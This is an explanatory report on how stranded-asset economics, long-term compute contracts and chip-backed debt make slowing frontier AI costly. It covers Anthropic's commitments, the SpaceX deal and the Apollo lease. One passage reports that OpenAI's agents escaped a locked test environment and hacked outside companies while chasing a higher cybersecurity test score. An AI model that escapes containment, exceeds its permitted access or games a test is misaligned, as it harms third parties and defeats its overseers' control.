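# Sunk compute investment as an obstacle to slowing frontier AI

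## Stranded assets and what it means to slow frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. That work takes very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them, and companies commit to much of this spending years before it brings in income. Banks, bondholders and shareholders provide the money because they expect AI to keep improving and gaining customers, and much of their money comes back only if that happens.

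Since 2023 a growing number of people, including some heads of AI companies, have argued that AI is improving faster than anyone can make it safe, and that governments or the industry may have to slow it down. One reply is that too much money has already been invested to do so. Energy policy has dealt with versions of this reply for decades. Coal plants, oil fields and nuclear reactors also cost large sums before they earn anything, so a rule that closes them early causes their owners a loss, which they have strong reason to resist. Economists, accountants and regulators have developed tools for measuring that loss, and these also apply, though imperfectly, to chips and data centres.

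### Sunk costs and stranded assets

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. If a haulage firm buys a lorry for 100,000 euros and could resell it the next day for 70,000, it has sunk 30,000. A firm that has poured the foundations of a power station has sunk nearly all the money it spent on them, because they have almost no resale value.

A stranded asset is one that loses value earlier than its owner planned because of a new rule, technology or market change. *Introduction to Special Issue*, by the Oxford researcher Ben Caldecott, explains that several professions arrived at the idea separately. Accountants ask whether an asset is worth less than its book value and, if so, write it down, which they call an impairment. Economists ask whether the asset still earns a return over the life its owner assumed when investing. Electricity regulators met the problem in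 the 1990s, when the United States and Britain opened their power markets to competition. Utilities had built plants expecting captive customers to pay for them over decades. Competition removed that assurance, and regulators called the resulting fall in the plants' value "stranded costs". In 2013 Caldecott and colleagues proposed a definition broad enough for all these professions, covering assets that have suffered "unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations, or conversion to liabilities".

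By then climate campaigners had taken up the idea. *Unburnable Carbon* (2011), a report by the London think tank Carbon Tracker, estimated that the world could emit 886 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over fifty years and still meet its climate target, and that 565 billion tonnes of this remained by 2011. Burning all proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release 2,795 billion tonnes. The report concluded that the owners could burn only a fifth of these reserves without capturing the carbon. If governments met the target, the owners would hold a great deal of fuel that they would never sell.

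The argument was older than its new proponents knew. Caldecott later traced it to a 1989 study by Krause and colleagues, who argued that a limit on emissions would lower fossil-fuel companies' share prices, and that governments might need to offer owners financial incentives to accept the risk.

Assets can be stranded without any government rule. Railways stranded canals, and steamships stranded sailing ships. In Caldecott's more recent example, the American shale gas boom pushed down the price of coal in Europe, and new, efficient European gas plants lost their market as a result. He judged such ordinary risks much more material in the short to medium term than the prospect of governments enforcing a carbon budget. AI chips can likewise lose value because better chips come out, and a loss that would have happened anyway is not a cost of slowing down.

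### What an owner loses by closing early

Under the run-or-close rule, an owner keeps an asset running as long as it earns more than it costs to run, whatever it cost to build. Running costs are all the costs that would end with closure, such as fuel, staff and maintenance. They exclude interest on the construction loan, which the owner owes either way.

Suppose a government orders the asset to close. The owner loses what it would still have earned above its running cost in each of the years that the order takes away, less whatever the asset is worth in another use. Money due in ten years is worth less than money today, so the calculation discounts each year's earnings:

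L = Σ (pₜ − cₜ) × qₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ − V, summed over the lost years t = 1 to T

Here p is the price of a unit of output, c the cost of producing it, q the number of units, r the discount rate and V the value in another use.

Suppose a 500-megawatt coal plant runs 4,000 hours a year and earns 20 euros per megawatt-hour above its running cost. It produces 2 million megawatt-hours and clears 40 million euros a year. If a new rule closes it ten years early, the owner loses 400 million euros, worth about 281 million today at a discount rate of 7 per cent. If a battery developer would pay 50 million for the site and its grid connection, the loss falls to 231 million.

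This sum doesn't include the construction cost, so the owner loses 281 million whether the plant cost 300 million or 3 billion to build. The loss depends on the margin and the time left. It drops to about 70 million with a margin of 5 euros instead of 20, and to about 72 million with two years left instead of ten. Estimating what a closure would cost the owner therefore requires forecasting prices, and an owner who hopes for compensation has an interest in forecasting high ones.

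The company's accounts will show a different number. If the plant cost 900 million euros and the owner spreads this evenly over 40 years, the books still carry 225 million with ten years to go, and closure forces the owner to write that off. The 225 million is the part of the original outlay that the owner has yet to charge against profits, while the 281 million is income that the owner will no longer receive. Disputes over stranded assets are often muddled because one side is thinking of the book value and the other of the lost income.

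Past investment affects how hard a closure is, even though the building cost drops out of the sum. To repay 900 million over 40 years at 7 per cent, the plant must clear about 67.5 million a year, or roughly 34 euros per megawatt-hour. A company that expects exactly this margin will do no better by building than by investing elsewhere at 7 per cent, so it loses nothing if the government forbids it to build. If the government lets it build and then forbids it to run the plant, it loses 900 million. The market is the same in both cases, but once the plant is built the company can no longer get its money back. For the same reason, old plants stay open in poor markets, at margins between zero and 34 euros that would be too low to justify building them.

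### When past spending sways people

The owner described so far considers only the future, but people also consider what they have already spent. The sunk-cost fallacy is the habit of continuing with something because of past spending when its prospects alone would not justify it.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company with a 10-million-dollar project to develop a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90 per cent complete, a competitor brings out a similar plane that is faster and cheaper to operate. About 85 per cent of people said the company should spend the last tenth of the budget. When Arkes and Blumer left out the earlier spending, only about one person in six wanted to invest the money. They also ran a field study in which a theatre gave a discount to randomly chosen season-ticket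 buyers. Those who had paid full price went to more plays over the following months, although all ticket holders could see the same plays at no extra charge.

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), the economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue that letting past spending influence a decision is not always a mistake. Past spending can be informative, since a project that has absorbed years of work may be close to success. It can affect reputation, since people who abandon projects find it harder to recruit partners for the next one. It also uses up money and time, so someone who has spent most of a budget on one plan may be unable to afford the alternative, however good it looks. All of this could easily apply to an AI company. One that has raised and spent billions on a single site cannot simply start again with another plan, and one that cancels a large chip order may wait longer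 for its next one.

A company's decision to continue after heavy spending does not by itself show whether its managers are making an error. The difference matters for policy. If executives or ministers are reluctant to slow down only because they hate to waste money, better advice might change their minds at no cost. But the loss in the formula would remain even if everyone reasoned perfectly, and reducing it requires paying the owners or finding another use for the asset.

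### Training, inference and compute

Compute means the chips used for AI work and the processing time on them. Training builds or improves a model by using thousands of chips to adjust its internal numbers over weeks or months. Inference runs a finished model for users. Each question or task takes some processing time, which customers pay for by subscription or by use.

Under the run-or-close rule, inference resembles the coal plant selling power. It earns money now, and a company will keep using a chip for it as long as the income exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep. Training is more like building the plant, because it costs money now and earns it back later through inference on the new model. A company that stops training gives up that future income but also avoids a large expense, so its net loss is smaller than its training budget would suggest.

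Much AI hardware can both train models and serve them to users. A chip that may no longer be used to train the next frontier model could still serve the current one, so V in the formula is probably above zero for compute. How far above zero depends on how many other chips would be moved to serving at the same time.

A slowdown is any deliberate limit on how fast frontier AI improves, from slower progress ("pacing") to a full halt ("pause"). People who call for a slowdown rarely ask developers to retire finished models.

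### Calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

The first widely noticed call to slow frontier AI appeared eight days after the AI company OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that covered all the key developers, and for a government moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. Other AI development could continue. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading developer announced a pause. Measured by the formula, the request was modest, because companies would lose half a year of training but still earn revenue from every existing model. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with 134,015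 signatures, went much further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it, which could mean a halt with no end date.

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became the first frontier company to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and said it thought AI might be close to building its own successors. Scientific American reported that Anthropic loosely modelled its proposal on arms-control treaties for intermediate-range missiles, and wanted the leading laboratories to take part and to be able to show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa,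 a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he doubted the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to go on at full speed.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that heavy investment makes stopping impossible, because OpenAI depended on growth as much as almost any company and still paused alone. However, pausing temporarily to fix a fault is different from agreeing to a lasting limit.

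Employees of the leading AI companies released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" a week later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories, and by 2 August Willison (2026) gave the total number of signatories as 1,324. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for intentionally slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read this as a deliberate choice that let people sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. An early count found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed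 the statement as companies.

The signatories, who are the people closest to the work, also described the obstacle as competitive, with every company and every country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their text contains nothing about investors, leases or debt. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed together but whoever slows alone falls behind. Its reporters also raised a financial obstacle, noting that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on the AI story.

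Amodei, who had signed, set out his own plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the swarm of agents that escaped from OpenAI could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

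Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. The 2023 proposal had made little sense to him because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also maintained that developers would keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. That may be true of their positions relative to one another, but lenders and landlords who counted on all of them growing could still lose money.

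On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, under which each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of its four layers limits the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei signed but told reporters that the Accord was only "a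 start".

In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The law he outlined would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators embedded in the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and pace the frontier more generally. By the end of 2026, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down was asking for a speed limit and arguing against a halt. A speed limit and a halt would leave very different amounts of compute idle.

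### The claim under test

Fifteen months earlier, Amodei had given another reason why a pause could not happen, in an interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison for Collison's podcast *Cheeky Pint*. The episode's page is titled *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*, and a forum post, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, reproduces the exchange and dates it to 6 August 2025. Collison asked whether the larger danger was that clumsy regulation would hold AI back and deprive people of its benefits. Amodei answered that he did not advocate a pause and thought one impossible. He cited geopolitical adversaries who would carry on regardless, and then the money. He suggested that anyone who proposed even slight restraint met resistance, and said of his own experience, "I have many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me". He favoured a trade in which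 the economy grew by 9 per cent a year instead of 10 and the difference bought insurance against the risks.

Amodei was in a position to know, but he did not want a pause in 2025 and so had little reason to play down the obstacles to one. A year later he was publicly proposing a slowdown, and Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the idea of preparing for one. The capital was still there. The day after the signing of the Accord, Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale pointed to a valuation above 2 trillion dollars, and that OpenAI was seeking at least 30 billion dollars of new money at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion. This investment did not prevent the proposal from being made, though it may yet help to keep it from becoming law.

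"Capital" here also refers to both expected profits and money already spent. A valuation of 2 trillion dollars reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn, and most of that sum is not money spent on chips. Shareholders who hope for enormous profits would oppose a slowdown even if every data centre were rented by the hour and nobody had sunk any money. The claim that sunk investment blocks a slowdown is narrower. It is that money already committed to chips, buildings and long contracts makes a limit on frontier AI much harder to impose than it would have been before. In the same way, the coal company lost nothing the day before it built and 900 million the day after.

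If competition is the main obstacle to slowing frontier AI, companies should drop most of their objections to a verifiable limit that binds all their rivals, including those in China. If sunk investment is the main obstacle, owners and lenders should keep resisting even a universal and perfectly enforced limit, because it would still leave them with idle machines and bills to pay. Their resistance should also be weaker where the hardware has little time left to earn money or has other profitable uses, or where someone else has agreed to bear the loss. The first step in testing this is to work out how much a company would still owe if it stopped using the compute.

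## Long-term contracts for compute

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the computing power they use under contracts that run for years, and they must pay some of the rent whether or not they use the capacity. In the formula for an owner's loss, running costs reduce the loss because an owner that shuts down stops paying them, as a coal company stops buying coal when it closes its plant. An AI developer that slows down doesn't save the rent it is committed to pay, so the more of its compute it rents on these terms, the more a slowdown would cost it.

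### The scale of the spending

The largest cloud companies own most of the buildings and chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle will together invest more than $700 billion in 2026, according to a projection cited by St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*. That would be nearly double the earlier level, with about three-quarters of it going to AI. The companies' February guidance for the year was $200 billion for Amazon, up to $185 billion for Alphabet and up to $135 billion for Meta, according to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*.

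Developers' promises to buy compute overlap with cloud companies' spending on data centres. Anthropic has promised Amazon $110 billion, for example, which would repay part of what Amazon spends on them. Adding the two totals would therefore count some machines twice.

In early September 2026, the news site The Information put Anthropic's compute deals at $517 billion, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared with $750 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, appeared on 26 October with the total blank. An amendment on 2 November gave the total as about $895.4 billion, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A second amendment, on 10 November, raised it to $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and related infrastructure.

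EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all of the remaining $449 billion, about half of the total, falls between 2031 and 2045. A one-year pause in 2027 would therefore overlap with less than a tenth of the total.

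OpenAI's figures are less firm because they come from investor presentations and press reports, and they describe what the company intends to spend, which may be more than it has signed for. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026, and a presentation in July put it at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The target could presumably fall as well. The company also owns very little. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, found that it had no debt and had spent only $46 million on capital investment in a quarter. If a slowdown stranded the machines behind ChatGPT, most of them would belong to other companies, and OpenAI's own loss would depend almost entirely on the contracts it had signed.

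### Who pays for unused capacity

A purchase obligation is an enforceable promise to buy. A buyer who changes its mind must still accept the goods or pay whatever the contract sets for cancelling. Anthropic has promised to buy capacity on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and estimates that this will cost $125 billion to $150 billion. The final sum depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver, how Anthropic deploys it and the eventual price. Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of contractual obligations.

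Take-or-pay is a stricter arrangement, long familiar from natural gas. The buyer promises a minimum payment and owes it even if it takes less. If M is the minimum and U is the value of what the buyer actually uses, then

payment = the larger of U and M

Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is $110 billion over ten years. If it used only $80 billion of capacity, it would owe Amazon the other $30 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Until it reaches the minimum, an extra hour of computing costs it nothing. A limit on training that cut its usage by a third would therefore not save it any rent, and under the run-or-close rule it should use the spare hours for anything that earns more than zero.

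When a tenant leases a building before construction, the landlord often uses the signed lease to borrow the money to build it. The tenant typically owes no rent until the landlord hands over the building, and the landlord bears the risk of delay. After that, the tenant owes the same rent whether or not it uses the building. Amazon alone had $165 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Such leases probably also explain why Anthropic's schedule runs to 2045, since the last of its three big cloud contracts ends in 2036.

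An option gives the buyer the right to purchase but not the obligation. If the buyer lets it lapse, it loses only what it paid for the option, and the supplier has to find another customer. Anthropic has similar flexibility in an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips and installs them in dedicated facilities. It secures the data centre space early but, according to its filing, delays committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". It makes sense to leave the chip decision until last because chips wear out or become outdated fastest.

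### Headline sums and locked-in sums

The terms Anthropic disclosed for its largest suppliers vary a good deal. Zinner (2026) went through them contract by contract in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, and Sean gives the amended figures.

| Supplier | Sum | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
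| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same for Microsoft, or Microsoft does not deliver (for that part only) |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |

It matters a great deal whether a contract's sum is "at least" or "up to". Anthropic owes the three cloud minimums "regardless of actual usage", and they come to $276.2 billion, about 31 per cent of the $895.4 billion total at the time. This part of the total most clearly supports the claim that money already committed makes a slowdown harder, since Anthropic would still owe all of it even if it decided it needed less compute.

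Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, Amended* that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is conditional or can be cancelled. Some of these deals take effect only if the supplier can raise money, find a site or win regulatory approval. Nscale, a neocloud (a company that rents out AI chips and usually borrows to buy them), has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. $34.9 billion of the commitment with Lambda, another neocloud, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion before October 2027.

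Excluding the conditional deals, Anthropic is bound to pay at most $681.6 billion, including leases on chips that outside lenders finance. The binding amount is smaller if, for example, this total counts the SpaceX contracts beyond the date when Anthropic could end them.

### The SpaceX contract

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, the data centres that SpaceX's AI business uses for its models. SpaceX described the terms in its share prospectus, in a passage that Willison reproduced. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after two months of lower payments while the capacity came online, for a total of about $45 billion over three years. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

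The final prospectus, in June, added that neither side could give notice during the first three months. Anthropic was therefore bound for about six months in all, at a cost of no more than $7.5 billion, about a sixth of the headline figure.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June terms with those in Anthropic's filing and shows that the deal had grown by October. The monthly price would now be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December, and the maximum total had risen to $120.5 billion. The deal now had two agreements, with fixed periods ending in January and March 2027, and the 90 days' notice could begin only after those periods ended. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would be out of one agreement by early April and the other by the end of May. Between October 2026 and then it would pay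 less than $25 billion, roughly a fifth of the maximum. That locked-in sum was still a small share of the total, but it had tripled in a few months.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The company later told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, that if the agreements ended, the capacity would be used for its own models or "would easily be redeployed to other customers", because frontier compute was scarce. That is plausible if a single customer leaves. If a government limited every developer at once, that scarcity could disappear, and SpaceX would be left with the chips and whatever it owed on them. A cancellation clause shifts the loss from the buyer to the supplier. Such a loss would matter to SpaceX, because a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the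 third quarter.

Leaving would cost Anthropic money too. PitchBook (2026) estimated in its second-quarter research that an emergency move off SpaceX's capacity would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service. This estimate assumes that Anthropic would still need the compute. A developer that left because it had agreed to train less would not have to replace all of the capacity, so it would avoid much of the cost.

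Short-term contracts also cost more in normal times. Anthropic told investors that in the third quarter of 2026 it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at a significantly higher price than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. This contributed to an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Some of the extra cost probably reflects buying at short notice in a tight market. Still, a developer that wanted to be free to slow down would have to keep paying more for the same compute than rivals with long contracts.

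### Whether a government order would release the buyer

Commercial contracts often provide for events that neither side controls. A force majeure clause excuses a party that cannot perform because of a war, a flood or, in many contracts, an act of government. A change-in-law clause settles who bears the cost of a new legal rule. The public does not know whether the big compute contracts contain such clauses or how they are worded. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits attached to Anthropic's registration statement, which include a chip lease, several financing agreements and two office leases, but neither the cloud contracts nor the SpaceX agreements. Anthropic also redacted large parts of the commercial documents it did file. SpaceX argued that it did not have to file its Anthropic agreements, partly because either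 side could end them easily.

The prospectus summarizes the three cloud contracts, and the only grounds for ending them that Zinner and Sean report are a serious breach by the supplier and, with Microsoft, failure to deliver the capacity. A new law is not one of them, which suggests that Anthropic has no simple right to cancel because a government has limited training, although the "adjustments and exceptions" to the Google and Amazon minimums could include some relief.

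If a contract doesn't address government orders, general law can excuse a party when such an order makes performance impracticable, and American courts have applied this to take-or-pay contracts. In *International Minerals v. Llano* (1985), a potash producer in New Mexico had promised to take or pay for a minimum quantity of natural gas. It needed less gas after changing its process to comply with a new state air-pollution rule, and a federal appeals court excused it from paying for the gas it did not take. A developer under a legal cap on training would probably cite this case. Its supplier would reply that the developer could still use the chips to serve existing models, so the cap had made the contract less profitable but not impracticable. Courts have generally been unwilling to excuse take-or-pay buyers merely because market conditions became unfavorable.

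When a government restricts frontier AI, who bears the loss on a compute contract may depend on whom the order addresses. If a government ordered data centres to switch off, the supplier could not deliver, and the buyer would have a good argument that it owed nothing for capacity it could not have used, leaving the supplier with the loss. If the government instead told developers not to train above some threshold, the supplier could still provide the capacity, and the developer would probably have to keep paying.

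A voluntary slowdown would leave a developer in the weakest position under its compute contracts. If it chose to train less, or agreed with its rivals to do so, it could not claim that an order had prevented it from using the capacity, and it would owe every minimum payment in full. Developers with large commitments therefore have a reason to prefer a binding rule to a voluntary agreement, and to lobby over the rule's wording.

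### Why the contracts presume growth

A developer has to order compute long before it knows how much demand there will be. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more, given that he expected AI equal to a "country of geniuses" within one or two years. Amodei replied that revenue might lag behind the technology. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years. If the trend held, he said, revenue could reach $1 trillion by the time the capacity was ready, so in theory the company could order $1 trillion of compute a year. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

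Errors in forecasting growth compound when a company buys compute years ahead. Suppose a company has revenue of 1 today and expects it to grow tenfold each year, so it orders compute costing 100 for two years from now. If revenue grows fivefold each year, which would still be extraordinary, it reaches 25 and the bill is four times as large. If the growth arrives a year late, revenue is 10 and the bill is ten times as large. Amodei concluded that being wrong by a single year could bankrupt a company that had bought compute on the assumption that the trend would continue, and he accused unnamed rivals of taking this risk without understanding it.

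He had already described Anthropic's answer in December 2025, when he said that it planned around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat about nine times in ten. This margin protects the company if customers buy less than it hopes, but it may not protect it from a legal limit on better models.

Anthropic is still relying on growth to meet its commitments. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due in the following twelve months. Without growth, payments to suppliers would use up all of its revenue, leaving none for salaries. But it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a year without growth.

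Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, little more than a hundredth of what it has since promised to pay. It told investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

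Some of the money for these payments also depends on growth. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing, but it can defer part of this if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones. If Anthropic grew or expanded its capacity more slowly, both companies could hold back money while Anthropic still owed them minimum payments.

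## Debt secured on chips, leases and data centres

Lenders will finance chips, as they do buildings leased before construction, if a tenant has promised to rent the chips for long enough to repay the loan. Much of the money behind frontier AI therefore comes from banks, insurers and private credit funds, which are repaid only if developers keep paying rent.

AI-related lending has grown quickly. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), one market estimate put AI-related debt issued in 2026 at $599 billion by late November, and a Federal Reserve measure that counts different kinds of debt had passed $680 billion by October. The Federal Reserve's figure for the whole of 2023 was $130 billion.

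### Anthropic's chip lease

In June 2026, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with its competitor Blackstone and several global banks, agreed to lend $34.5 billion to finance more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI described the terms in a case study, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

The deal starts with Anthropic's promise to lease racks of chips for five years. A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for one deal, borrows money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic. The rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan. If the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

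Financing the hardware through a separate company, or special-purpose vehicle (SPV), suits everyone involved. The lenders know which rent and machines secure their loan. Broadcom, the chip company that supplies the systems, makes its sale without borrowing the purchase price, and Anthropic gets the hardware without paying for it up front. Apollo (2026) described the deal as the largest private financing ever and praised AI compute for its "contracted cash flows". The Bank of England, however, has warned that SPVs can make it hard to see who carries the risk.

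The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and should have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If a slowdown began before then and Anthropic took fewer racks, the lenders would not lose the money they had not yet paid out.

They have divided the loan into three parts, called tranches, which differ in who gets paid first.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
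|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24.0 billion | 5.75 per cent | Before B | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5 per cent | After A1 and A2 | No |

A backstop is a stronger company's promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if the borrower or tenant stops paying. Broadcom's covers the senior tranches, reportedly up to $29 billion. The junior lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders because they have no backstop and are repaid after them. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap, which is $660 million a year on $24 billion, as the most that the backstop could be worth.

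### The yearly payment

A simple calculation shows how heavy the rent might be. It is only an illustration, since the real repayment schedule may differ, for instance by leaving a large sum to the end. With Treasury yields between 4 and 5 per cent, the three tranches together cost about 6 per cent. A borrower who repays a loan D in n equal yearly payments at an interest rate r pays

payment = D × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

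Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at 6 per cent interest would take about $8.2 billion a year. That is about 17 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026, which was $47 billion, but nine-tenths of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which was about $9 billion. Anthropic and its suppliers arranged much of the financing early in 2026, before revenue jumped, so the lenders were relying heavily on growth that had not yet happened.

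Most of that growth has happened. If this lease were its only commitment, Anthropic could now pay the rent with income from its existing models, even if a limit on training held its revenue flat. But it has also promised to pay many other suppliers.

On the same assumptions, the SPV would still owe $28.4 billion after one year, $21.9 billion after two, $15.0 billion after three and $7.7 billion after four. Chips also lose value quickly, so how well the racks protect the lenders depends on whether Anthropic repays faster than the hardware depreciates.

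### If Anthropic stopped paying

Broadcom would decide first. It could take over the lease, which would make sense if it had another customer for the machines, or arrange for the SPV to sell the racks. Sale proceeds would go to the senior lenders first, and Broadcom would then cover anything they were still owed, up to its limit. The junior lenders would get only any sale proceeds left after the senior lenders were repaid.

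Suppose that the SPV had borrowed the full $34.5 billion and repaid none of it. Leaving aside missed interest and the cost of selling, the losses would fall as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders lose | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 29 | 4.5 | 1 |

If the loan covered the full price of the racks, a 13 per cent fall in their value would wipe out the junior lenders. As long as Broadcom could pay, the senior lenders would lose money only if the racks fetched less than $1 billion. Their 5.75 per cent return is mostly compensation for the risk that Broadcom fails to pay.

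As with the chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, the racks would be hardest to resell if governments had limited every developer at once.

The companies in this chain have different reasons to oppose a slowdown. As long as Anthropic pays the rent, it alone bears the cost, because it is paying for capacity it may no longer need for training. If the rent stopped, Broadcom would have by far the most at stake, and would also lose future sales. The junior lenders come next, while the senior lenders have little at stake unless Broadcom itself is in trouble. Apollo also runs a retirement business, and the Federal Reserve lists pension funds, insurers, mutual funds and banks among those that may bear losses if the AI boom reverses. Ordinary savers could therefore have a small stake in Anthropic's rent.

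Lenders gain much less than shareholders from fast progress. An A2 lender earns 5.75 per cent whether Anthropic grows tenfold or barely at all. Lenders therefore have good reason to fight a rule that stopped developers from serving customers, but little reason to fight a limit on the pace of new models that left existing revenue intact.

The lenders hope to make more loans. The platform that Apollo, Broadcom and Blackstone set up is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips for frontier developers. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, that could mean as much as $690 billion of borrowing, and a slowdown would put most of it in doubt. But none of this money is sunk, because it has not yet been lent. The lenders would lose the fees and interest they expected to earn on it.

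### The buildings that house the chips

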